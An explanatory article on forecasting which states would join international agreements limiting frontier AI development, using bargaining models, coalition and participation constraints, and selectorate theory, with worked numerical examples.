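# Forecasting which states will join international agreements on frontier AI, from bargaining and leaders' survival incentives

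## What does it mean to forecast which states will join an AI agreement?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. These systems could help people mount cyberattacks or make weapons, and some researchers fear that later ones will escape human control. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed international agreements to limit how companies and states develop them. Such an agreement would do little if the most important states stayed out, so judging whether it would work requires asking which states would join.

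Political scientists and economists have studied the same problem in trade, arms control and pollution. Their main tool is the formal model, a simplified and usually mathematical description of what each government wants, what it can do and what it expects the others to do. A forecaster applies the model to the facts of a particular negotiation to derive a prediction. Before doing so, the forecaster has to decide what "joining" means.

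### Degrees of participation

A state can endorse an agreement, sign it, ratify it, comply with it and stay in it. Each step involves more participation than the one before, and many states stop before the last one.

To endorse is to voice support for a text or a principle. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the title "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations and not creating legal duties, although some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. When a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs it shows that it is willing to continue the process and takes on a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies, which gives its government time after signing to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.

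Complying means doing what the treaty requires, which a state may fail to do even after ratifying it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, warns that countries may sign safety agreements but secretly continue AI development through classified programmes or private companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, treats participation and compliance as separate decisions, so a state can join and then cheat. The last stage is staying in the agreement, and a state that complies under one government may withdraw under the next.

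Two cases show how far apart these degrees are. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. By that account, the two leaders endorsed a principle. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that the day before, Trump had told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements don't contradict each other, because a principle without inspectors regulates very little.

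The other case is a verified limit on training, the computation that produces an AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and having inspectors monitor the chips. Developers had already exceeded that limit when the proposal appeared.

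A forecaster might have said in early October 2026 that the United States and China would "probably agree on AI by the end of the year". Bessent's account shows that the forecast was correct if endorsement counts as agreement, but the handshake in November is no evidence that it was correct if agreement means ratifying a limit on training. A forecast that doesn't specify the degree of participation can hardly turn out wrong, so it is not very useful.

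### What joining costs and what staying out is worth

The two cases also differ in depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*). Suppose a country would charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that lowers the tariff to 95 percent is shallow, and one that lowers it to 50 percent is deep. If the country was going to cut its tariff to 50 percent anyway, the second treaty has no depth.

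Depth matters to a forecaster because states choose which treaties to write, so a long record of states joining and keeping treaties may only show that most of them demanded little. Records of shallow agreements are therefore a poor guide to deep ones. Downs and his co-authors compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still play with few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. In their worked example, two countries deter cheating on a tariff treaty by threatening to put their tariffs back up. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

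A verified limit on training would be deep because it would stop work that companies and governments want to do and open them to foreign monitoring. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, contributors Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled that verification would mean intrusive monitoring of military and economic secrets.

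Whether a state accepts such costs depends on its outside option, meaning what it expects to get if it does not join. For someone with a job offer, the outside option is their present job, and the new job has to be worth at least as much. Economists call this condition a participation constraint. For an agreement, the constraint is that joining must be worth at least as much as the outside option, either to the state or to its leader. A deal that benefits the state may fail the constraint for its leader, for example if signing it would make the leader lose the next election.

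Nobody knows for certain how things would go outside an agreement, so models use expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-two chance of a prize worth 10 has an expected utility of 5.

In an example with invented numbers, an agreement is worth 1 to the state that leads in AI. Outside the agreement, the leader races its rival. The race ends in catastrophe, worth 0, with probability 0.2. If there is no catastrophe, the leader has a 0.8 probability of winning, which is worth 1.5, and losing is worth 0. The outside option is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, which is less than 1, so the leader joins. If the leader instead puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1, the outside option is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08, and the leader refuses. If the rival then offers concessions that raise the agreement's value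 to the leader to 1.1, the leader joins.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues more generally that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning the race may still find a treaty worth joining, and that a lagging state could offer concessions to get the leader to join. But the example also shows that such conclusions are fragile. The prediction flipped because one government's estimate of the danger moved by ten percentage points, and nobody has a good way to measure that estimate from outside.

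### When each state's choice depends on the others

So far the leader has chosen as if its rival's behaviour were fixed, but each government's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. The models therefore look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no one could do better by changing only their own choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with two friends who favour different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

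The same thing can happen with AI. In one region of their two-state model, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing while the other races ahead. Pausing together and racing together are then both equilibria. To predict which will occur, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the model, such as how far the two governments trust each other.

When many states are involved, a further difficulty is that each may gain from the prevention of an uncontrolled superintelligence whether or not it helped. Roussel and colleagues treat such a superintelligence as harming the developer and its rivals alike. If they are right, preventing one is a public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, like the light from a lighthouse.

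Free riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it, as when a shipowner steers by a lighthouse but pays nothing towards it. Suppose each of ten states can spend 3 on a precaution that gives all ten a benefit of 1 each. If they all spend, each state gains 10 for its outlay of 3. But a state that declines saves 3 and loses only 1, so each is tempted to decline, although all would be worse off if all did. In the same way, a country might welcome a limit on AI training that others observe while leaving its own data centres unrestricted.

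### Pivotal states

A state is pivotal if its decision determines whether an agreement can work or whether other states will join. Treaty drafters sometimes make states pivotal by law. According to the United Nations guide, a treaty may require a certain category of states to consent before it enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, lists 44 states that must ratify it first. It has never entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and some have not signed it.

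The United States and China are pivotal to an agreement on frontier AI because most of the work happens there. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a unilateral American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, an agreement missing either country would fail almost at once, while one limited to the two would fail later. Scher and colleagues expect that the two together could draw in nearly every other state through influence, shared benefits and, if necessary, sanctions. They want the treaty, so their expectation needs testing against what coalition models imply.

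States that control chip production matter to an AI agreement even if they build no frontier AI themselves. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very few firms can make them. The most advanced chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, which depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. Governments that grant or refuse export licences for these goods help to decide which other countries can compete in frontier AI, and inspectors who want to count new chips would have to start at the factories. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so a treaty open only to recognised states would leave it out.

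### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast answers a question with a deadline, such as whether, by 31 December 2028, the United States and China will both have ratified a treaty that caps the computation used to train AI models. A resolution rule defines in advance what counts as yes. It might require that both governments have formally exchanged or deposited their instruments of ratification, the documents that record a state's consent. A joint statement would not be enough, nor would the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the two governments agreed to in September 2026, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

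The answer should be a probability, because readers can interpret "likely" in very different ways. Once the date has passed, anyone can grade the forecast with a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 on each.

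A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a good forecaster will sometimes give 0.2 to things that happen. A better test is whether the forecaster's average score over many questions beats the score from always forecasting the base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. Suppose states ratified three out of ten comparable treaties by the deadline. A forecaster who says 0.3 every time scores 0.49 on each of the three that were ratified and 0.09 on each of the other seven, for an average of 0.21. A model that cannot get below 0.21 on those ten is no improvement on the base rate. It is hard to decide which treaties are comparable. Shallow declarations and intrusive arms treaties will have very different base rates, and a forecaster who uses the base rate for the first to predict the second will be far too optimistic.

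Recent models of AI agreements do not make forecasts in this sense. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes its national values and monitoring costs as illustrative inputs. Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a loss of control would have to seem before a pause served each state's interest. Both works identify conditions under which states would hold back, but getting a probability from them requires judging how likely those conditions are to hold.

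### Three families of model

The models that could supply such probabilities fall into three families, and each predicts a different thing.

Bargaining models predict the policy that negotiators will settle on, such as how strict a cap on AI training will be. They calculate this from what each participant wants and how much influence it has. The best-known forecasting model of this kind is the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility model. The name refers to his particular model, although many others also calculate expected utilities.

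Models of leaders' survival predict a leader's choice. The prediction is based on whether signing would please or alienate the people whose support keeps a president or a party secretary in office. Two countries with the same national interest in a treaty may behave differently because their leaders depend on different supporters.

Coalition models predict which states will join an agreement. They usually take its terms as given and solve for a set of states that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

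Of the three, only the membership list directly identifies who will join. A bargaining model might correctly predict that negotiators will settle on a moderate cap without predicting whether the US Senate would give the consent a president needs to ratify it. The model's users still have to work out which states would accept the resulting policy, and a mistake there can make the membership forecast wrong even when the model got the bargaining right.

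## How does a bargaining model turn positions, influence and priorities into a forecast?

Bueno de Mesquita has built two well-known bargaining models, the expected-utility model and its successor, the Predictioneer's Game. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) summarised the first and introduced the second.

Bueno de Mesquita has never published the older model's computer code, which belonged to his former firm, and his papers describe the model in pieces that aren't always consistent. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, assembled the pieces into a procedure that other people can run.

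### Three numbers for each actor

The expected-utility model needs three numbers for each actor, which may be a state, a ministry or a company. The first is its position, the point on the scale that it argues for. Wise, Lester and Efird (2015), in *An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)*, point out that this is a bargaining stance and may not be sincere. The second is influence, the actor's potential to move others if it tried its hardest. The third is salience, the priority it gives to the issue. A powerful actor with other priorities may exert less pressure than a weaker one for which the issue is vital. Multiplying influence by salience gives the weight that the actor actually exerts.

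One of Bueno de Mesquita's data sets, which Scholz and colleagues reprint, covers ten European governments that disagreed over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany wanted four years and France ten. He gave the two equal influence, but rated the issue's salience, or priority, at 80 for Germany and 60 for France. Ireland had little influence and a salience of only 10, so its preference for seven years hardly counted.

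These numbers usually come from interviews with specialists. According to Scholz and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita has not published how he collects and interprets their answers, although everything else depends on this step.

In this invented example, five states are negotiating a limit on AI training. On their scale, 0 means no limit and 100 means a verified halt.

| State | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience ÷ 100) |
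|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 70 | 63 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 20 | 90 | 18 |
| E | 30 | 15 | 40 | 6 |

A forecaster can already get two rough predictions from the table. The weighted mean is the sum of each position times its weight, divided by the total weight, which gives 7,040 ÷ 197 = 35.7. The weighted median is the position at which the running total of weight, counted from the bottom of the scale, passes half of 197, or 98.5. A contributes 80, E brings the total to 86, and B takes it to 149, so the weighted median is B's position, 40.

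The expected-utility model relies on the median because it treats bargaining as something like a vote. In a contest between two positions, each state backs the one nearer to its own, and its vote is its weight multiplied by how much nearer that position is. In a contest between 40 and 10, A casts 80 × 30 = 2,400 votes for 10, while the other four states cast a total of 3,390 for 40. The weighted median wins every such contest.

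### Whether to challenge

The model then simulates rounds of bargaining, in which every actor decides whether to challenge each of the others by demanding that it adopt the challenger's position. To decide, the actor compares the expected utility of challenging with that of leaving the other alone.

Suppose C is thinking of challenging A. A might simply give in because the issue isn't worth the trouble. Bueno de Mesquita uses the target's salience as the probability that it will resist, so a target with a salience of 80 resists with probability 0.8. If A resists, C has some chance of winning. The value of challenging is

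s × [p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(lose)] + (1 − s) × U(win)

where s is the target's salience as a fraction, p is the challenger's chance of winning against resistance, and U is the challenger's utility from each result. If C wins, A moves to C's position. If C loses, C has to move to A's.

C could also wait and hope that A moves of its own accord. The value of waiting is

Q × U(status quo) + (1 − Q) × [T × U(better) + (1 − T) × U(worse)]

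where Q is the probability that the target stays put. Bueno de Mesquita sets Q at 0.5 when he has no separate estimate. T is the probability that a move by the target would help the challenger.

To work out T, he assumes that an actor that moves voluntarily will move towards the weighted median, because people care about their own standing as well as policy. He explains in his 2002 book that an actor may give up its position to gain credit for brokering a deal. Thirdwave's *Predicting Politics* (2022), a page on a personal website, reproduces the passage.

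If the target is on the far side of the median from the challenger, moving toward the median brings it closer to the challenger, so T is 1. If the target lies between the median and the challenger, the move takes it further from the challenger, so T is 0. If the challenger lies between the target and the median, the answer depends on how far the target moves. Scholz and colleagues assume that it moves all the way to the median and check whether it ends up nearer to the challenger than before.

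The remaining term, p, is the challenger's chance of winning, which depends on third parties. Each state backs whichever of the two rivals has a position closer to its own, with votes counted as before, and p is the challenger's share of all the votes cast.

| State | Votes for C's position (70) | Votes for A's position (10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 80 × 60 = 4,800 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 30 × 60 = 1,800 | 0 |
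| D | 18 × 60 = 1,080 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 6 × 20 = 120 |
| Total | 2,880 | 4,920 |

B is 30 points from each rival, so it helps neither. C's chance is 2,880 ÷ 7,800 = 0.37.

Let C's utility be 1 if it wins, 0 if it loses, 0.5 if nothing changes and 0.7 if A drifts to the median. A's salience is 0.8, so challenging is worth 0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.50. T is 1 because A is on the far side of the median. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60, which is more than challenging, so C waits.

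Salience enters this calculation twice, so it strongly affects the result. If A's salience were 40 instead of 80, A would be less likely to resist and would also cast half as many votes. C's chance of winning would rise to 0.53 and the value of challenging to 0.81, while the median and the value of waiting would not change. C would then challenge A, despite A having twice its influence, because A was paying less attention to the issue.

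Suppose that A's salience is back at 80 and B moves from 40 to 60. B is then much closer to C than to A, and it casts 63 × 40 = 2,520 votes for C. C's chance rises to 5,400 ÷ 10,320 = 0.52, and challenging is worth 0.62. But B's move also makes waiting more valuable, because it shifts the weighted median from 40 to 60. If A drifts to the median, it comes 50 points closer to C instead of 30. C values a shift of 30 points at 0.7 and a complete win, which is a shift of 60 points, at 1. On a straight line between these values, a shift of 50 points is worth 0.9. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, up from 0.60, so C still waits.

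### How positions move

So far only C has made a calculation. In the full model, each member of a pair estimates both its own prospects and the other's, which makes four estimates per pair. All players know one another's positions, influence and salience, but not how much the others value each outcome, so their estimates can be wrong.

The estimates differ because actors differ in their appetite for risk, which Bueno de Mesquita infers from how exposed they are. He adds up what all the others would expect to gain by challenging a particular actor. If the total is large, he reasons that the actor has chosen a dangerous position over a safer one, so it must be comfortable with risk. He first runs the calculations as if every actor were neutral toward risk, uses the results to give each actor a risk score, and then repeats the calculations with those scores. The inference may be wrong, since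 a government that dislikes risk might still hold an exposed position because its voters insist on it.

The model predicts the result of each encounter by comparing what the two sides expect to gain or lose from a challenge. If both expect to gain, they clash. If both expect to lose, nothing happens. If one expects to gain and the other to lose, the weaker side makes concessions. It gives in completely if it expects to lose more than the stronger side expects to gain, and otherwise the two compromise.

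With the original positions, where B is at 40, A's chance of beating C is 0.63, and C's salience is 0.6. If A attaches the same utilities to winning, losing and waiting as C does, challenging C is worth 0.78 to A and waiting is worth 0.60, so A expects to gain 0.18 from a challenge. C would be about 0.10 worse off if it challenged A, as calculated above. Scholz and colleagues read Bueno de Mesquita as saying that the weaker side then concedes a share of the distance between them equal to the smaller of these two amounts divided by the larger. Using unrounded figures, that share is 0.59, so A's offer would move C down by about 35 points, from 70 to 35.

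C need not accept that offer, since each actor may receive several in a round. An actor accepts the offer that its rivals can best enforce, and if several are equally enforceable, it takes the one that requires the smallest move. B is nearer to C, so it may well ask for a smaller move. When every actor has chosen, they all move, the forecaster recalculates the median, and a new round begins.

The actors cannot plan many rounds ahead. Bueno de Mesquita (1997), in *A decision making model*, describes them as boundedly rational and presents the model as a practical tool that gives up some theoretical purity. Bargaining ends when another round would change the median too little to be worth the delay. Under majority rule, the median at that point is the forecast. A different voting rule can produce a different forecast from the same bargaining.

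### What the reconstruction found

Scholz and colleagues checked their version against graphs that Bueno de Mesquita had published of the car-emissions dispute. The graphs show which governments expected to gain or lose by challenging one another. Their results agreed with his for Belgium and France, in that every government they could compare fell in the same quadrant as in his graphs. His graph for the Netherlands did not match their results for that country but did match their results for Luxembourg, and they concluded that the published graph was in error.

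They obtained these matches with Q set at 1, which means that a rival left alone never moves. With Q at 0.5, Belgium and Greece moved to different quadrants in the results for the Netherlands. That is a large effect for a number that the forecaster usually has no evidence about. The five-state example is also sensitive to Q. With Q at 1, waiting is worth 0.50 to C wherever the median is. When B is at 40, C still waits, but only narrowly, because challenging is worth 0.495. When B moves to 60, C challenges, which reverses the decision that looked settled at Q = 0.5.

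The reconstruction also did not converge. The median delay was 8.4 years after the first round, then stayed at 9.9 years for four rounds. That looked stable, but the median then fell to 7.4 and rose to 8.8 and 9.6. The mean stayed between 7.3 and 7.6 throughout. A forecaster who stopped after the fifth round would have predicted a delay two and a half years longer than one who stopped after the sixth. Bueno de Mesquita's published forecast was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate a little longer.

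Scholz and colleagues could not reproduce the main example in his 1997 paper with Q at either value. Their version may differ from the original in some detail, and that difference may have caused the instability. That would still be a concern, because it would mean that three specialists who read all the relevant papers could not reconstruct the model from them. Other researchers have responded by writing open-source models of the same general type, including the toolkit that Wise and colleagues describe.

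### What the Predictioneer's Game changes

In the expected-utility model, a challenger can only demand that a rival adopt its position. In the Predictioneer's Game, actors can also propose a position between their own and their rival's, and they can threaten each other. *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) sets out the order of moves for a pair of players. The first player decides whether to make a proposal. The second accepts it or makes a counter-proposal. The first can then offer a compromise or try to coerce the second, for example by threatening to cut off its supply of chips. If the first offers a compromise, the second can negotiate or try coercion. Whoever faces coercion can give in or fight back, and fighting back harms both players.

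A player's best move depends on its opponent's type, which it doesn't know. The opponent may be a hawk, which would rather accept the losses from coercing others than compromise, or a dove, which would rather compromise. It may also be retaliatory, and fight back when coerced, or pacific, and give in to avoid further losses. At the start, every player assigns a probability of 0.5 to its opponent being a hawk and 0.5 to its being retaliatory.

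Players then revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief from evidence. Suppose a hawk in A's situation would issue a threat 80 percent of the time and a dove 20 percent of the time. State C at first thinks A is equally likely to be either. If A issues a threat, C's probability that A is a hawk rises to (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and C will then be more careful about provoking A. The solution of each game is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every player's moves are the best available given its beliefs, and its beliefs are consistent with the moves it has seen.

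Each pair of players plays two games, one with each player moving first, because neither knows who will speak first. With N players there are N(N − 1) games in every round, which is 20 for the five states in the example and 240 for the 16 countries and blocs that Sprinz and colleagues used to represent the Paris climate talks. In principle the model should also include games among three or more players. Bueno de Mesquita writes that this problem is close to insurmountable, so he lets the other players affect each two-player game through the support they would give to either side.

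The forecaster also has to supply a fourth number for each actor, its resolve. Despite the name, a higher score means more willingness to compromise. An actor that scores 0 would refuse any compromise, while one that scores 100 wants an agreement so badly that it would accept any outcome. Resolve affects whom an actor supports, because the model's utility function assigns higher values to actors with similar positions and similar resolve. A state that badly wants a deal will therefore find a flexible rival easier to back than an obstinate one with the same position.

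Resolve also determines which proposals an actor takes seriously. A proposal is credible if the actor would give in to coercion by the proposer, or if its distance from the actor's current position is less than the actor's resolve score. Suppose C, at 70, has a resolve score of 30. B proposes 45, D proposes 80 and A proposes 20. The first two are within 30 points of C's position, so they are credible. A's proposal is 50 points away, so C can ignore it unless A can coerce C. C then moves to the average of the credible proposals, weighted by the influence and salience of the states making them, which is (63 × 45 + 18 × 80) ÷ 81 = 53. The forecast for the round is the weighted average of all credible proposals, smoothed with the averages from the rounds before and after.

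Sprinz (2024) explains in *The Predictioneer's Game*, a set of course slides, that the model recalculates every input in each round, not only positions. An actor can gain influence, lose interest or become more stubborn from one round to the next. The players look only one round ahead, and bargaining stops when the average player expects to do worse in the next round than in the current one. In the version that Sprinz and colleagues used for Paris, a single player with a veto could also end the bargaining.

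Some parts of the model are rules of thumb rather than game theory. Bueno de Mesquita calls the stopping conditions "arbitrary heuristic rules", and he uses other rules of thumb to estimate the costs of coercion and to change the inputs between rounds. His 2011 article doesn't spell these out because, he says, other people's rules would probably be as sensible as his, and it leaves their effect on the forecasts to future work. When he removed the players' uncertainty about each other's types, the forecasts got worse, and he takes this as a sign that his rules capture something real. This is some evidence that the rules help, but a different set might help more or produce a different forecast. A user who doesn't know the rules can't tell which parts of a forecast come from them and which come from the theory.

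Uncertain inputs are easier to deal with, because the forecaster can run either model many times with slightly different values for influence, salience and the other inputs, and report the range of results. Bueno de Mesquita commonly gives a 95 percent interval. That interval accounts for errors in the data but not for the possibility that the model's rules are wrong.

### Trading across issues

Both of Bueno de Mesquita's models deal with one issue at a time, but diplomats often trade across issues, giving way on something that matters less to them in return for something that matters more. He warns that his models are likely to do worse where the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and can trade favours. Negotiations on AI may well be like that, since a government that wants inspections could offer chips or lower tariffs in exchange.

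The Exchange Model, developed by Frans Stokman and Reinier van Oosten, models such trades. It assumes that if no one trades, everyone expects the outcome on each issue to be the weighted mean of the actors' positions. It then identifies pairs of actors that could both gain if each gave way on a different issue. A trade goes ahead only if neither partner has a better one, and the model sets the terms so that both gain the same amount.

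Suppose that A and C also disagree about chip exports, which A wants to restrict and C wants to free. The issue has a salience of 20 for A and 90 for C. In return for a concession on chips, C agrees to drop its demand for a strict limit on training and support A's position of 10. This lowers the weighted mean on training from 35.7 to 26.6, a shift of 9.1 points. If we measure gains as salience multiplied by the shift, A gains 0.8 × 9.1 = 7.3 and C loses 0.6 × 9.1 = 5.5. For both to gain equally from the trade, A has to let the expected outcome on chips move 11.6 points toward C's position. A loses 2.3 and C gains 10.5 from that move, which leaves each with a net gain of 5.

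State D took no part in this trade, but it wanted a strict limit on training and now expects a much weaker one, a loss of 8.2 by the same measure. Stokman and his colleagues call such side effects externalities and track them. They expect an important actor to oppose the final package if it loses more from others' trades than it gains from all the trades together. Unlike the weighted mean alone, the Exchange Model therefore gives at least a hint about who might stay out.

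After the trades, the actors begin another round from positions between where they started and what they agreed. The more salient the issue, the closer they return to where they started. The modellers usually stop after ten rounds because experience suggests this is enough. They also assume that every actor knows the others' positions, salience and influence, and that trading partners keep their promises. Promise-keeping is a strong assumption for rival states bargaining over military technology.

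### From an outcome to a list of members

All three models produce a point on a scale. For the Paris talks, Sprinz and colleagues drew up 13 scales, including one for how legally binding the emissions targets would be and another for how much money governments would promise to raise. None measured which states would join. They recount that the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but never ratified it, and that Canada later left. A perfect forecast of the treaty's text would not have predicted either outcome.

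The models were built to predict collective decisions, which Sprinz and colleagues define as arriving at a single decision that "binds all actors". In a parliament, the weighted median makes sense as a forecast because the losing side has to obey the law. But a treaty does not bind a state that refuses to join it. If other states outvote A, they may produce a text that A dislikes, and A can then stay out.

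To predict membership, the forecaster also needs a participation constraint, under which a state joins only if it expects at least as much from the agreement as from staying out. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 to a state whose position it matches exactly, and 0.01 less for every point of distance between them. If the outcome is 40, the agreement is worth 0.70 to A, 1.00 to B, 0.70 to C, 0.60 to D and 0.90 to E. If A, which leads in AI, expects 0.75 from staying out and the others expect 0.50, then A refuses and the others join.

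A would join if the outcome were 35, because the agreement would then be worth 0.75 to it, but not if the outcome were 35.7, the weighted mean. An error of less than one point in the predicted outcome can therefore change the forecast of whether the most powerful state joins. In Bueno de Mesquita's most favourable test, the new model's average error was about nine points.

The bargaining models do not include a state's outside option, meaning how well it would manage with no agreement, so that information has to come from another source. A position of 10 shows only that a state wants a weak limit. A country with the world's best AI companies and a country with none might both argue for 10, the first because it expects to win a race and the second because it wants cheap access to AI systems. The second might sign almost any agreement in the end. The "status quo" in the models' formulas does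 not measure the outside option either. In the older model it means that a particular rival keeps its current position, and in the Predictioneer's Game its value depends on how far a player is from the weighted mean.

The two steps also affect each other. B's value of 1.00 was based on the limit applying to A. If A stays out, B may decide that limiting its own companies is pointless and stay out too. Negotiators who foresee this may weaken the text to keep A in, so the threat of refusal should affect the bargaining itself. A forecaster who runs the bargaining model first and applies the membership rule afterwards will miss that effect.

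Another approach is to make joining itself the issue and run a separate model for each country, with a scale from rejecting the treaty, through endorsing and signing it, to ratifying it. The actors would be the president, legislators, ministries, the armed forces and AI companies. As a precedent, *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) applies an open-source model much like Bueno de Mesquita's to decisions within the Chinese elite about state-owned energy companies.

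This would answer the right question, but it would require far more information, much of it about closed governments. The models also treat equal distances on the scale as equal political distances, but the step from signing to ratifying may be much harder than the step from endorsing to signing. A senator's position would still depend on what the treaty required and on whether China had joined, so the forecaster would have to predict those things before running the model.

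## How does a leader's need to stay in office change the decision to join?

The decision to sign a treaty usually falls to a president or party leader who wants to stay in office. Such a leader may refuse an agreement that would benefit the country because it would hurt the people who keep the leader in power. Selectorate theory is an attempt to work out when leaders will do this. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) set out the underlying model, and *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003) gave the full account.

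### Public and private goods

The theory describes any political system with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how many votes a winner needs. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party members, and the winning coalition may be a small group of powerful officials.

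The leader has a budget for keeping these supporters happy. She can spend it on public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, or on private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to her supporters. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the choice between public goods and private rewards with a leader who has $1,000. If she spends it all on a public good, everyone in the country gets a benefit worth $20. If she needs only 10 supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100 supporters, she can give each of them only $10, so they will prefer the public good. The theory therefore predicts that leaders who need large coalitions will provide more public goods.

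Most policies mix the two kinds. Many African governments, for example, bought crops from all farmers at less than the world price but gave cheap loans, fertiliser and seed to the farmers they wanted to reward. A limit on AI training could work similarly. It would make everyone safer, but a government that issued permits for the training still allowed could favour companies its supporters own.

### Why supporters stay loyal

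A challenger can try to win over the leader's supporters by promising to spend the whole budget on them. But they risk being left out, because once in office he can choose a new coalition from the whole selectorate. In the model, nobody knows whom he will favour until he takes power, so each supporter's chance of a lasting place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate (W/S). That chance is 2 percent for a coalition of 20 in a selectorate of 1,000, and 50 percent for a coalition of 100 in a selectorate of 200.

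The leader survives if her supporters do at least as well with her as they would by defecting. Leaving aside their personal liking for her, the condition is

v(m) ≥ (1 − δ) × v(R) + δ × [(W/S) × v(m) + (1 − W/S) × u(m)]

where m is the amount the leader spends in each round and R is the whole budget. The value of that spending is v to a supporter, who gets both kinds of goods, and u to someone outside the coalition, who gets only the public goods. The last term, δ, is the weight that people give to the next round compared with this one. The left side is what a supporter gets by staying. The right side combines the challenger's generous first round with the later rounds, in which the supporter may or may not have a place.

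The condition is simplest when the leader can offer only private goods and their value is proportional to the money spent. People outside the coalition then get nothing, so u is 0, and the leader has to spend at least (1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δ × W/S) of her budget. If δ is 0.9, that share is 10 percent when W/S is 0.02 and 18 percent when W/S is 0.5. The leader can therefore spend less to keep a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, because its members have more to lose.

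A leader can pay patient supporters even less. If δ falls to 0.5, the two shares rise to 51 and 67 percent, because impatient supporters care more about the challenger's first payment and less about losing their places later. This result is unusual, since in many theories of cooperation patience helps good government.

Leaders who spend less on their supporters can save more for a crisis. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that such leaders should therefore last longer, but this is a conjecture added to the model, in which the incumbent always survives. The conjecture fits the broad pattern that democratic leaders stay in office about half as long as autocrats, on average.

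### The leader's participation constraint

These pieces make it possible to write down a leader's participation constraint. Suppose an agreement on AI gives everyone a safety benefit of b. It also destroys an amount C of industry rents, meaning profits above what companies would earn in open competition, and the leader has been sharing those rents among her W supporters. Each supporter's net gain from the agreement is then

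b − C ÷ W

In the model, the leader already gives her supporters the least that will keep them loyal, so she can't make them worse off without losing their support. If a challenger promises to stay out of the agreement, the leader can sign safely only if joining leaves her supporters no worse off, or if someone compensates them for the loss.

Let b be 1 and C be 50. With 20 supporters, each supporter gains 1 in safety and loses 2.5 in rents, a net loss of 1.5. With 100 supporters, each loses only 0.5 in rents, a net gain of 0.5. If each country has 1,000 inhabitants, it gains 1,000 in safety at a cost of 50. The agreement easily meets both countries' participation constraints, but not the constraint for the leader with the small coalition.

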